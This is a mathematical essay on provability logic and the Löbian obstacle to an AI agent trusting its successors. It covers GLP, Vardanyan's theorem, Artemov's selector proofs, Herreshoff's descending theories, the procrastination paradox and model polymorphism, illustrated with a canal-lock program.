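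The second box makes some results about cooperation more general. Let one FairBot search for proofs in T and another in U, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ △p. CS gives △p → □△p, and □△p is equivalent to □q and hence to p. So △p → p is provable, and Löb's theorem for U gives p. The two FairBots therefore cooperate even if neither theory contains the other. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) shows that the simplest rule for fixed points also holds with two boxes. If a formula is either box applied to A(p), replacing p with ⊤ in it gives a fixed point.

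In ER, we lose the easy calculation with worlds. Suppose some world w is accessible through △. The ER axiom would require □φ → φ to be true at w for every φ. Let φ be a letter that is true everywhere except at w. If only worlds below w are accessible from w through □, then □φ is true at w and φ is false. So in ordinary models, ER would require that no worlds be accessible through △. That would make △⊥ a law, which it isn't. Visser found more complicated models that work. All nine logics for pairs of theories that Becker counts are decidable, but nobody has classified every logic that some pair of theories might have.

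### A box for each kind of claim

Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP, introduced in 1986, has infinitely many boxes, [0], [1], [2] and so on. Each obeys the axioms of GL, including Löb's. Two more schemes connect them:

[n]φ → [n+1]φ

¬[n]φ → [n+1]¬[n]φ

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, interprets [0]φ as ordinary provability of φ in T, and [1]φ as provability of φ in T with the help of some true sentence of the form "this never happens". Each higher box allows true sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers.

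On this reading, the trust formula [1]([0]φ → φ) is a theorem. If [0]φ is true, the first scheme gives [1]φ, which implies the trust formula. If [0]φ is false, the second scheme gives [1]¬[0]φ, which also implies the trust formula. The stronger prover can trust the weaker one because it can decide which formulas the weaker one proves.

GLP can also separate the assumptions needed to trust proofs of different kinds of claim. The sentence ¬[0]⊥ expresses that T is consistent, which is enough to trust T's proofs that the water never passes the red mark. If T is sound, ¬[1]⊥ is equivalent to reflection for claims that something eventually happens in every case, such as "every boat eventually reaches the top". A parent could therefore add ¬[1]⊥ as a single axiom and trust T's proofs of such claims without adopting the whole reflection principle. But Löb's axiom for [1] still prevents the parent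 from proving the corresponding sentence about its own enlarged theory.

A successor couldn't use [1]φ as its criterion for acting, because no algorithm can check which "never" sentences are true. A program can search only for [0]-proofs, though the higher boxes are useful for describing what a parent assumes. GLP doesn't contain CS for the same reason. T may be unable to prove that a [1]-proof exists, because that could require proving the extra sentence true.

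### Quantifiers and Vardanyan's theorem

Neither kind of extra box lets the parent write "for every action". If we add quantifiers, with B(b) for "the successor takes action b" and S(b) for "b leads to G or ∅", the parent can state what it knows and what it wants:

∀b (B(b) → □S(b))

∀b (B(b) → S(b)).

The second still doesn't follow from the first, because Löb's theorem also applies to sentences with quantifiers. But the formula now covers the whole set of actions.

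We would like a logic that proves exactly the quantified formulas whose arithmetical translations are all provable in PA. A formula belongs to this set if every translation has a proof, so the definition has the form "for every x there is a y that passes a mechanical check", which logicians call Π₂. No algorithm can decide all statements of this form. The corresponding set of propositional formulas has a definition of the same form but is decidable by Solovay's theorem. De Almeida Borges and Joosten call this "a little miracle" in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (2021).

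Logicians hoped to axiomatize provability logic with quantifiers too. The natural candidate was GL combined with the ordinary rules for "for every", but Franco Montagna found a formula that PA proves under every interpretation and this logic doesn't prove. Vardanyan and McGee then independently showed that no program can list axioms that yield exactly the formulas PA proves under every interpretation. They proved that the set of these formulas is Π₂-complete, which means that it is as hard as any set defined by a condition of the form "for every x there is a y such that R", where a program can check R. One such set contains the programs that halt on every input. If a program could list the axioms, a program could also list all the theorems, and from them all the programs that halt on every input, which is impossible.

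Vardanyan showed that the result holds even with only one single-argument predicate and no nested boxes. Visser and de Jonge extended it to most other theories. A parent can still use a sound list of rules, but the list will always omit some valid inferences. When a proof search fails, the parent may not be able to tell whether the inference is invalid or a rule is missing.

This does not apply to the lock formulas above, because b is their only variable. De Almeida Borges and Joosten report that Artemov and Japaridze proved the one-variable fragment decidable. The parent needs formulas outside that fragment if it has to relate actions to moments or to later generations. *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) describes the known exceptions to Vardanyan's theorem as few and very limited.

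Montagna also showed that the fixed-point theorem fails for quantified GL. For some formulas A(p) in which every p is inside a box, no formula of the language solves p ↔ A(p). The diagonal lemma still gives an arithmetical sentence that solves it, and the usual argument from Löb's axiom still shows that any two such sentences are provably equivalent. A successor whose rule refers to itself therefore still has well-defined behaviour, even if no simpler quantified formula describes it.

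### A decidable fragment with quantifiers

De Almeida Borges and Joosten recover decidability by removing negation, implication and □. Their logic, QRC₁, builds formulas from ⊤, predicates, "and", "for every" and ◇. A predicate stands for a set of axioms, "and" and "for every" combine sets, and ◇φ says that the axioms φ are consistent with the base theory. A statement φ ⊢ ψ means that the base theory proves that anything provable from ψ's axioms is also provable from φ's. They presented the logic in *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (2020) and showed a year later that it proves exactly the statements of this form that hold in arithmetic.

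Suppose A(n) stands for the axioms that generation n of the lock program uses. QRC₁ proves

◇∀n A(n) ⊢ ∀n ◇A(n),

which says that if the axioms of all the generations are consistent together, then each generation's axioms are consistent. The converse isn't derivable, because two generations could use individually consistent axioms that contradict each other. This is useful for a parent that worries only about floods, for which consistency is enough.

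QRC₁ can state an assumption about the successors' theories, but it can't state that a particular successor is safe. "The successor acts only if it has a proof" needs an implication with a box inside it, and "if the successor acts, the outcome is acceptable" needs another implication. The single ⊢ allows only one comparison between two sets of axioms, which is not enough to describe how the successor decides.

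Löb's axiom makes no difference in the language of QRC₁. De Almeida Borges and Joosten show that QRC₁ is the positive fragment of both quantified GL and a weaker logic that has □φ → □□φ but not Löb's axiom. QRC₁ still reflects the second incompleteness theorem, because φ ⊢ ◇φ is never derivable.

### Naming the proof

The box says that a proof exists but not which one. In the 1990s Sergei Artemov developed the Logic of Proofs, which replaces □φ with t:φ, "t is a proof of φ". Its terms can be combined. If s proves φ → ψ and t proves φ, then s·t proves ψ. The term !t stands for a proof that t is a proof of φ, and s+t proves whatever either s or t proves. The logic also has the axiom

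t:φ → φ.

PA proves t:φ → φ for every particular t and φ. A calculation settles whether t is a proof of φ. If it is, PA proves φ, and if it isn't, PA proves that t:φ is false. The conditional follows in either case. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, traces the idea to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938.

PA proves x:φ → φ for each number x separately. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, whose hypothesis, □φ → φ, is equivalent to the universal statement ∀x (x:φ → φ). Gadsby points out that PA even proves that all these instances have proofs. But PA can't in general prove the universal statement, because the Barcan formula fails.

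Self-reference also causes less trouble when it concerns a named proof. Fix a number t, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "t is not a proof of S". If t were a proof of S, S would be true by the axiom above, so t would not be a proof of S. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves S by some proof other than t, whereas Gödel's sentence has no proof in PA.

A parent can therefore trust a proof that the successor hands over, but not the bare statement that the successor has one. In an intermediate case, the successor hands over a proof t that a proof of φ exists. If PA is sound, it proves t:□φ → φ for each particular t, a result Gadsby credits to Nogina. But when t is correct, the obvious way to prove this conditional is to prove φ first, which doesn't help if every proof of φ is too long to write down. PA also can't prove in advance that every conditional of this kind has a proof, so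 a parent can check named proofs one by one, but this doesn't amount to approving the successor in advance.

### Can PA prove its consistency one proof at a time?

Artemov has used named proofs to argue that PA can prove its own consistency after all. Let C(x) be "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence ∀x C(x). Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, maintains that David Hilbert, who made consistency proofs a central goal of mathematics, treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2), … To prove a series, on this view, one gives an algorithm s, called a selector, that produces a proof of each member, together with a PA proof that the algorithm always works:

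PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x):C(x)).

Artemov's selector takes a derivation and finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas. It then uses a truth definition for formulas up to that limit, as in Pudlák's method, to construct a proof that every line of the derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is not. No single truth definition covers all derivations, so the method doesn't yield ∀x C(x). Artemov (2026) concludes that the usual statement that no system can prove its own consistency is false, and that a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI no longer exists. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to ZF.

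The mathematics is undisputed, but several logicians have questioned whether it amounts to a consistency proof. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Heck (2019) considered the similar statement ∀x □C(x) and showed that a fragment of PA proves its counterpart even for PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including each C(x), while if the theory is consistent, each C(x) is true and a calculation proves it. Artemov replied that this was not the proposal, and Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal version of the same thing.

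Artemov now requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. This excludes a selector that exploits a contradiction when it finds one. Artemov accepts that the formal statement alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of selector, but argues that Gödel's approach also needs an informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency. That seems a fair reply for a mathematician reading the proof, but it is less helpful for the lock program because the program has only formal statements.

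A theorem in Gadsby's paper shows what the parent would gain by accepting selector proofs. Suppose a calculation can check F(x) for each number x. Then PA has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves

¬□⊥ → ∀x F(x).

If F is C, this says that PA is consistent if PA is consistent. For claims such as "the water is below the mark at moment x", accepting selector proofs therefore has the same effect as reasoning in PA+1. A parent that accepts them could trust a successor that accepts only ordinary PA proofs of such claims. But if the successor also accepts selector proofs, it too is in effect reasoning in PA+1, and the parent needs a selector proof that PA+1 is consistent. Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no such proof. The Löbian obstacle therefore recurs for PA+1.

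### Giving up an axiom

We could also keep one unnamed operator and weaken its laws. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from logics of knowledge and belief, where Kφ means that an agent knows φ and Bφ that it believes φ. The proof of Löb's theorem works for K as well as □ if the agent can form the self-referential sentence L used in that proof, knowledge obeys distribution and necessitation, and an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ.

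The usual logics of knowledge satisfy the last three and also include Kφ → φ, because nobody can know something false. If the agent can form L as well, Löb's theorem gives Kφ for every φ, and the logic proves everything. The usual logics of belief have a similar problem. They include ¬B⊥, which means that a rational agent doesn't believe a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then gives B⊥.

Ahrenbach drops the fourth condition for both knowledge and belief, so the agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Ahrenbach also drops the principle that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it, since this principle and Kφ → φ together imply the fourth condition. One version of the logic replaces these with Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, which says that an agent who believes φ doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.

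This blocks Löb's theorem for belief. In a model whose single world is accessible from itself, let p be false. Then Bp is false, so Bp → p is true and the agent believes it, but the agent doesn't believe p. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with such beliefs would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could do so using Payor's lemma, which needs only distribution and necessitation.

However, the change is not enough for knowledge if the agent can form self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach says it should be able to. Let p be equivalent to ¬Kp.

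1. Kp → p, because knowledge is true.
2. Kp → ¬p, by the choice of p.
3. ¬Kp, from lines 1 and 2.
4. p, from line 3 and the choice of p.
5. Kp, by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

The argument never uses the condition that Ahrenbach removed. Models of the logic exist only because an ordinary modal language doesn't have to contain a sentence like p. To keep such sentences, we would have to restrict necessitation or the principle that knowledge is true.

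We cannot read K as provability in arithmetic either. For ordinary provability, □φ → □□φ holds whether or not we list it as an axiom. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence p for every predicate definable in arithmetic, so no such predicate can satisfy both Kφ → φ and necessitation unless PA is inconsistent.

The requirement that an agent not believe a contradiction has an arithmetical reading. Heck describes a notion due to J. Barkley Rosser, in which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ comes before it. PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts, because PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and only finitely many proofs come before that one. But the parent learns very little about the lock from this, because a successor that never believes 0 = 1 may still falsely believe that draining the canal is harmless. Ahrenbach's logic has no axiom Bφ → φ to rule that out.

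## An endless descending sequence of theories

A parent and its successor can't each prove the other's theory consistent, and the same holds for any longer circle of theories. The reflection tower avoids circles, but each handover uses up one step. The remaining possibility is an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which contains T and proves reflection for the next. Marcello Herreshoff found such a sequence. It lets every agent in an endless chain trust its successor, which the towers do not.

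### The simplest definition fails

Write Prₙφ for the arithmetical sentence "Tₙ proves φ". The obvious way to define Tₙ is to add to T, for every formula φ, the axiom

∀x (Prₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

Every theory refers to the one after it, so none can be defined first, but the diagonal lemma lets us define them all together. No theory has an axiom about its own proofs, which seems to prevent Löb's theorem from applying.

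Unfortunately, T₀ is inconsistent. If a sentence φ doesn't mention the levels, raising every level number in a T₀-proof of φ by one gives a T₁-proof of φ, because the axioms about T₁ become axioms about T₂. T proves that this always works, so T₀ proves Pr₀φ → Pr₁φ. T₀ also has the axiom Pr₁φ → φ, so it proves Pr₀φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves φ, even when φ is ⊥.

Shifting the levels takes some care when formulas inside the proof mention levels. Another argument avoids the shift and shows more clearly what a repair has to change. Let X be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

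1. Suppose T proves X. Each Tₙ contains T, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by its axiom for ⊥. So Tₙ is inconsistent, whatever n is, and X is true.
3. T can carry out lines 1 and 2, so T proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.
4. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ is inconsistent, as well as that it is consistent.

For line 3, T has to prove *for all n at once* that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁.

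### Trust with a condition attached

Herreshoff's repair makes each axiom conditional. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", and let the axioms of Tₙ beyond T be

ψ(n) → ∀x (Prₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

Assume that ZF is consistent. For any particular n, T then proves ψ(n) by decoding n and checking it. So Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, and an agent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

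T doesn't prove ∀n ψ(n), because that would prove ZF consistent. It doesn't even prove that every ψ(n) has a proof in T, because if some n coded a contradiction in ZF, T would refute ψ(n) and could still be consistent. Line 3 therefore fails. The repair depends on ZF being stronger than T. If ψ(n) were about contradictions in T itself, T would prove that every ψ(n) has a proof, as in Weaver's argument against reflectively coherent belief, and the sequence would collapse again.

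Each theory in the sequence is strictly stronger than the next. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because it can verify that a Tₙ₊₁-proof exists and then apply reflection, and it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't. But every theory in the sequence contains every finite stage of the reflection tower. Each one contains T and reflection for its successor, so each contains reflection for T, then reflection for T^+1, and so on, which means that even the millionth successor can prove that Hercules beats every hydra.

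Albert Visser constructed a sequence of this kind in 1988. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) proves Visser's theorem using the same condition about ZF.

### The first false line

We show that T₀ is consistent by reasoning in ZF, which can define truth for arithmetical sentences and prove that T is sound. Suppose that T₀ proves ⊥.

1. The proof ends in a false line, so it has a first false line. T's axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so this line must be one of the new axioms, ψ(0) → ∀x (Pr₁φ(x) → φ(x)).
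2. That axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves φ(x) for some x where φ(x) is false.
3. The T₁-proof of that φ(x) has a first false line too. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false.
4. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent.

ZF thus proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction by calculation and so prove its own consistency, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZF is. The later theories are consistent as well, because if Tₙ₊₁ were the first inconsistent one, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

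Łełyk and Walsh reach the same conclusion by starting at Tₙ and working back to T₀. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a contradiction in it. Then the condition in the new axioms of Tₙ is false, so they add nothing and Tₙ is just T. Tₙ₋₁ is T^+1, Tₙ₋₂ is T^+2, and so on back to T₀, which is T^+n. ZF proves that T^+n is consistent.

### A consistent theory that is wrong about numbers

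This second proof describes a hypothetical case in which the sequence is an ordinary finite tower, and T₀ proves that this case is the actual one.

To see why, we can add "every ψ(n) is true" as an axiom to T and to each Tₙ. Each enlarged theory still proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ refuted the new axiom, the axiom would be false by reflection. The enlarged T proves this for all n at once, so the argument against the simple definition applies and the enlarged T₀ is inconsistent. The original T₀ therefore proves that some ψ(n) is false, or in other words that ZF is inconsistent.

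T₀ also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance. It is still consistent because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these instances. The ordinary numbers are not a model of T₀. Every model of T₀ contains non-standard numbers, and ψ fails for at least one of them.

An agent reasoning in T₀ can prove that trust will last past generation one million in its line of successors, and likewise for any other generation it can name. It can also prove that some generation will have only T, and so will be unable to trust a successor that uses T.

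T₀ is therefore consistent but unsound, like PA plus □⊥. An agent that reasons in T₀ would wrongly expect a valve to close if the valve is set to close only when a contradiction in ZF is found. T₀'s proofs that the water *never* passes the red mark are still reliable, because consistency is enough for those.

A cleverer condition would not remove the defect. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only non-standard models.

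### What the classical theorems allow

Logicians studied endless descents long before anyone applied them to agents. Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that there is, and that its theories can be sound extensions of PA. They also showed that no such sequence exists if PA proves, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁.

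The argument with X above proves the second half. It does not apply to Herreshoff's construction, which fails the extra hypothesis because PA proves each link of the chain separately but does not prove that every link holds. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves the second half differently and also notes that descending sequences exist without this hypothesis.

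Pakhomov and Walsh also prove a stronger theorem that needs no such hypothesis. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence ("for every x there is a y that passes a mechanical check"). Sound theories are 2-consistent. They show that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists. Suppose D is true, and take such a sequence beginning with T₀. "From T₁ onwards, each theory proves the next 2-consistent" is then a true Π₂ sentence, so T₀ is consistent with it. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together these imply that the sequence without T₀ is another example, so T₀ is consistent with D. A weak base theory plus D can carry out this reasoning and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the combined theory is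 inconsistent, so D is false.

This explains why Herreshoff's theories must be unsound. Uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent. If some Tₙ were sound, every later theory would be sound too, and the theorem would rule out the sequence from Tₙ onwards.

An agent that asks for less trust can do better. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the condition ψ(n) but replaces reflection with consistency, so that Tₙ is PA plus

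ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

This axiom is true, so every theory in the sequence is sound. An agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next about claims that something never happens, which is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world". Fallenstein notes that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, eventually stops falling, because ordinals can't descend for ever.

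A general construction by Łełyk and Walsh includes a stronger case, in which each theory proves the next one 1-consistent (written ¬[1]⊥ in GLP). This justifies trusting the next one's proofs of claims such as "every boat eventually reaches the top". The condition at level n is now that no number up to n codes a proof, in a certain stronger theory, of a false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". If T is sound, so are all the theories built on it, since each adds only a true statement about the next. A lock program with this goal therefore doesn't need Herreshoff's unsound theories. However, confirming the condition for a given n may take an extremely long search for the numbers that pass the checks.

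### The button that nobody presses

Soares and Fallenstein use a small example to show how too much trust can go wrong. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It presses the button unless it has a proof that doing nothing is at least as good.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. If such proofs can be trusted, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, and the button is never pressed.

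The reasoning is easy to formalize in a theory with an axiom that its own proofs are true. Löb's theorem makes that theory inconsistent, so perhaps it is no surprise that it supports a bad decision. Herreshoff's sequence is more instructive because its theories are consistent and it still fails. The agent at step n reasons in Tₙ and trusts the proofs its successor will find in Tₙ₊₁, so it can prove that the button will get pressed, and it does nothing. According to T₀, the delays stop at the generation where ψ fails, since an agent left with T alone can't justify waiting, but ψ does not fail at any ordinary number.

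Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Soares and Fallenstein report that a scheme by Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle in this way, is vulnerable to almost the same form of the paradox.

If an agent and its successor both reason in ordinary set theory, the agent presses the button at once because it can't prove that what its successor proves is true. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how set theory solves the paradox. An agent seven steps up the reflection tower can use trust in its successor to justify putting off the task at most seven times. Fallenstein's sound sequence doesn't justify waiting, because the trust it allows doesn't cover claims that something will eventually happen.

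The sound sequence with 1-consistency does extend that far, so its agents may sometimes wait. But if one waits because it has proved that the button will get pressed, the proof is correct and a later agent presses it. If every search has a time limit, the waiting ends when some agent can't confirm its condition in time.

An objection in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* is that the agent has used recursion without a base case. If the relation between agents and successors is well-founded, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built this in, the button gets pressed, so it isn't clear there is a problem to solve. The diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. Fixing the number of handovers in advance brings back the finite tower, unless the number can somehow stay unspecified, as in the approach called model polymorphism.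 Requiring the agent to *prove* that its line of trust ends isn't enough either, because an agent in T₀ can prove this even though it is false.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest changing the goal so that delay has a cost. Let step t have weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum, and let u(t) and v(t) be the values, between 0 and 1, that the proposed action and the default action yield at step t. The agent departs from the default only if it can prove that the proposed action's weighted total is at least as large. This is equivalent to saying that for all s and r,

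∑ₜ≤ₛ γₜu(t) + ∑ₜ>ₛ γₜ ≥ ∑ₜ≤ᵣ γₜv(t).

The left side is the most the proposed action could still achieve given its first s steps, and the right side is what the default has achieved after r steps. If the values and weights are computable fractions with a computable sum, a calculation can check the inequality for any given s and r, and the whole statement is that it never fails. Fallenstein's sound theories can trust one another about statements of this kind. If doing nothing would in fact leave the button unpressed for ever, the total for doing nothing is 0, less than the total for pressing now. The inequality then fails for some s and r, so no consistent theory that contains PA can prove the whole statement.

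## Model polymorphism, or safety for an unspecified number of steps

In Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's endless sequences, each successor reasons in a different theory from its parent. Fallenstein also found a way for parent and successor to reason in the same theory. The parent proves that its successor is safe for κ steps, where κ is a number the theory never specifies. This idea was originally called parametric polymorphism and is now usually called model polymorphism.

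The theory, T_κ, adds a constant κ to the language of PA. It has PA's axioms, with induction extended to formulas that contain κ, and for every formula φ(κ, x) it has the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(κ, x) → φ(κ−1, x)).

Here □ means "provable in T_κ", so the axioms refer to the theory they belong to. The diagonal lemma allows this. Inside the box, a numeral replaces x but κ stays a symbol, so a proof of φ(κ, 5) has to work whatever number κ stands for. If such a proof exists and κ > 0, the axiom lets us conclude φ(κ−1, 5).

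### True for every value of κ

All the axioms of T_κ are true whichever ordinary number n we choose as the value of κ. We can show this by induction on n. If n is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are trivially true. Now suppose that all the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true when κ is n. Let κ be n+1, and suppose that T_κ proves φ(κ, m) for some number m. By our assumption, φ(n, m) is true, and this is the axiom's conclusion because κ−1 is n. So the axioms are also true when κ is n+1.

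The first few cases are easy to check by hand.

When κ is 0, the new axioms add nothing, and T_κ amounts to PA.

When κ is 1, the new axioms state that whatever T_κ proves is true with 0 in place of κ. To check this, we take any proof in T_κ and replace κ with 0 throughout. Every new axiom in the proof becomes trivial, which leaves a proof in PA, and its conclusion is true if PA is sound.

When κ is 2, whatever T_κ proves should be true with 1 in place of κ. If we replace κ with 1 throughout the proof, its new axioms become the axioms for κ = 1, which we have just found to be true, so the conclusion is true too.

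Adding the axiom κ = 1 to T_κ gives a theory that proves the same statements about numbers as PA^+1. Adding κ = 2 instead gives one that matches PA^+2, and so on. T_κ therefore covers every finite stage of the reflection tower without fixing which stage the agent is at.

Replacing κ with 0 turns any proof in T_κ into a proof in PA, so PA already proves every theorem of T_κ that doesn't mention κ.

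### Why Löb's theorem does no damage

Löb's theorem holds for T_κ, but the new axioms don't supply its hypothesis, □φ → φ. If φ doesn't mention κ, they give only

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ).

We could try moving the condition into the sentence. Let ψ be κ > 0 → φ. If T_κ proves ψ, the axiom gives ψ with κ−1 in place of κ, which is κ > 1 → φ. Löb's theorem requires κ > 0 → φ, so the case κ = 1 is missing.

Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would close this gap but make the theory inconsistent. The theory would then prove □⊥ → ⊥ unconditionally. This formula expresses the theory's own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

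### Safe for κ handovers

To apply this to the lock, we count handovers as steps. Let Safe(0, v) mean that program v keeps the water below the red mark until it hands over the lock. Let Safe(t+1, v) mean that Safe(0, v) holds and that Safe(t, w) holds for every program w that v might hand the lock to. The parent, v₀, hands over to a program v only after checking a proof of Safe(κ, v) in T_κ.

Suppose the designers have verified how v₀ itself controls the valves, so that T_κ proves Safe(0, v₀). T_κ can then prove Safe(κ, v₀) as follows.

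1. If v₀ might hand over to v, then □Safe(κ, v), from v₀'s code.
2. If κ > 0, every such v satisfies Safe(κ−1, v), by the new axiom.
3. If κ > 0, then Safe(κ, v₀), from line 2 and Safe(0, v₀).
4. If κ = 0, then Safe(κ, v₀) is just Safe(0, v₀).
5. Safe(κ, v₀), from lines 3 and 4.

The last line is what v₀ requires of any successor, so v₀ can hand over to an exact copy of itself. It can also hand over to a program that moves the valves in a new way, if that program keeps the same handover rule and T_κ proves it safe until its own first handover. The proof doesn't predict what any later program will do. The theory also stays the same from one generation to the next, so the rule tiles.

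Inferring "true" from "provable" reduces κ by one. The parent loses nothing, because one of the κ handovers has already happened by the time the successor takes over.

| κ | T_κ amounts to | What v₀ can infer from a proof of Safe(κ, v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA | nothing |
| 1 | PA^+1 | v is safe until it hands over |
| 2 | PA^+2 | v is safe until it hands over, and so is any program it hands over to |

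In each row, v₀ can infer just enough to prove Safe(κ, v₀). When κ is 0, v₀ needs no information about v because the claim ends at the first handover.

Since T_κ's theorems are true for every value of κ, Safe(n, v₀) is true for every n, and the water never passes the mark. But this argument assumes that T_κ is sound, so the designers can use it but v₀ can't.

### What does the agent believe about κ?

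Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the scheme in their 2013 draft but were not satisfied with it, partly because they found it unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in κ.

Such a belief would be strange in the lock example. T_κ proves Safe(κ, v₀), which means that the parent v₀ is safe for κ handovers, but it doesn't prove Safe(1, v₀), which means that v₀ is safe for one. If T_κ were inconsistent, it would prove that a program that floods the canal is safe, and v₀ could hand over to that program. So Safe(1, v₀) implies that T_κ is consistent, which T_κ can't prove. T_κ can't prove that κ is at least 1 either. An agent that weighed harms and benefits would have to decide how much a flood after ten handovers matters without being able to prove that κ is as large as ten.

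Quantified belief also remains incoherent, because Weaver's argument applies to T_κ too. The new axioms let T_κ derive its own consistency only under the assumption that κ > 0.

The scheme also lets the agent make little use of other machines' work. Suppose an identical machine beside the lock has proved Safe(κ, v). From the existence of this proof, the parent can infer Safe(κ−1, v) if κ > 0, but its rule requires Safe(κ, v). Like Weaver's machine with its assistant, it still has to check the proof itself. *Vingean reflection* calls this the imitation problem and notes that the agent trusts its copies about future decisions but not about the one it is making now. An agent has the same problem with a theorem it recorded last week without the proof.

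A commenter on that post argued that the agent should refuse to imitate its copy. Otherwise, someone could get the agent to take any action by telling it that it was about to take that action, because the agent would infer that it must have proved the action safe. On this view, some version of the agent must do the checking, and a scheme that counts down ensures this. The original poster replied by restricting the problem to a copy that decided without imitating anyone. This meets the objection, but the parent still has to be able to tell such a copy from one that only imitated another.

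Model polymorphism does better than the descending sequences when an agent examines its own code. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to shut itself down because it can't prove that it will be safe. In a descending sequence, it can avoid this by rewriting itself to use the next theory, but must then do so at every step. An agent using T_κ can leave itself unchanged. According to *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky argued that even this fails in spirit, because the agent trusts its later self only because that self comes later.

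### Pressing the button

Soares and Fallenstein warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent forever puts off pressing a button. Model polymorphism avoids the paradox.

Suppose the agent may do nothing only if T_κ proves that someone will still press the button now or within the next κ steps. When κ is 0, this claim is false if the agent does nothing, because only the present step counts. T_κ proves only statements that are true for every value of κ, including 0, so it doesn't prove the claim, and the agent presses the button immediately.

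If the goal is instead that someone presses the button *eventually*, the criterion doesn't contain κ. Then if T_κ proves that waiting is acceptable, PA proves it too. If PA is sound, an agent that waits because of such a proof is right to wait, and the button eventually gets pressed.

The same caution causes problems when a delay is legitimate. If lifting a boat takes three steps, T_κ can't prove that the boat will reach the top within κ steps, because this is false when κ is 0. A deadline of κ+3 steps leaves enough time, but the agent has to prove the case κ = 0 without trusting any successor. If it drops the deadline and aims only for the boat to arrive eventually, it loses the benefit of κ and is in the same position as it was with PA. Model polymorphism therefore works better for preventing floods than for getting boats through.

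### Willard's weaker arithmetic

Dan Willard found self-verifying theories, which prove their own consistency outright. They don't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because they lack some of the arithmetic that its proof requires. They take subtraction and division as basic operations and express x + y = z as z − y = x. They don't prove that such a z exists for every x and y, or the corresponding statement for multiplication.

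This matters because proofs have large code numbers, and a proof that another proof exists has an even larger one. A theory that can't prove that sums and products always exist can't carry out general arguments about such numbers, including the usual proof of □φ → □□φ.

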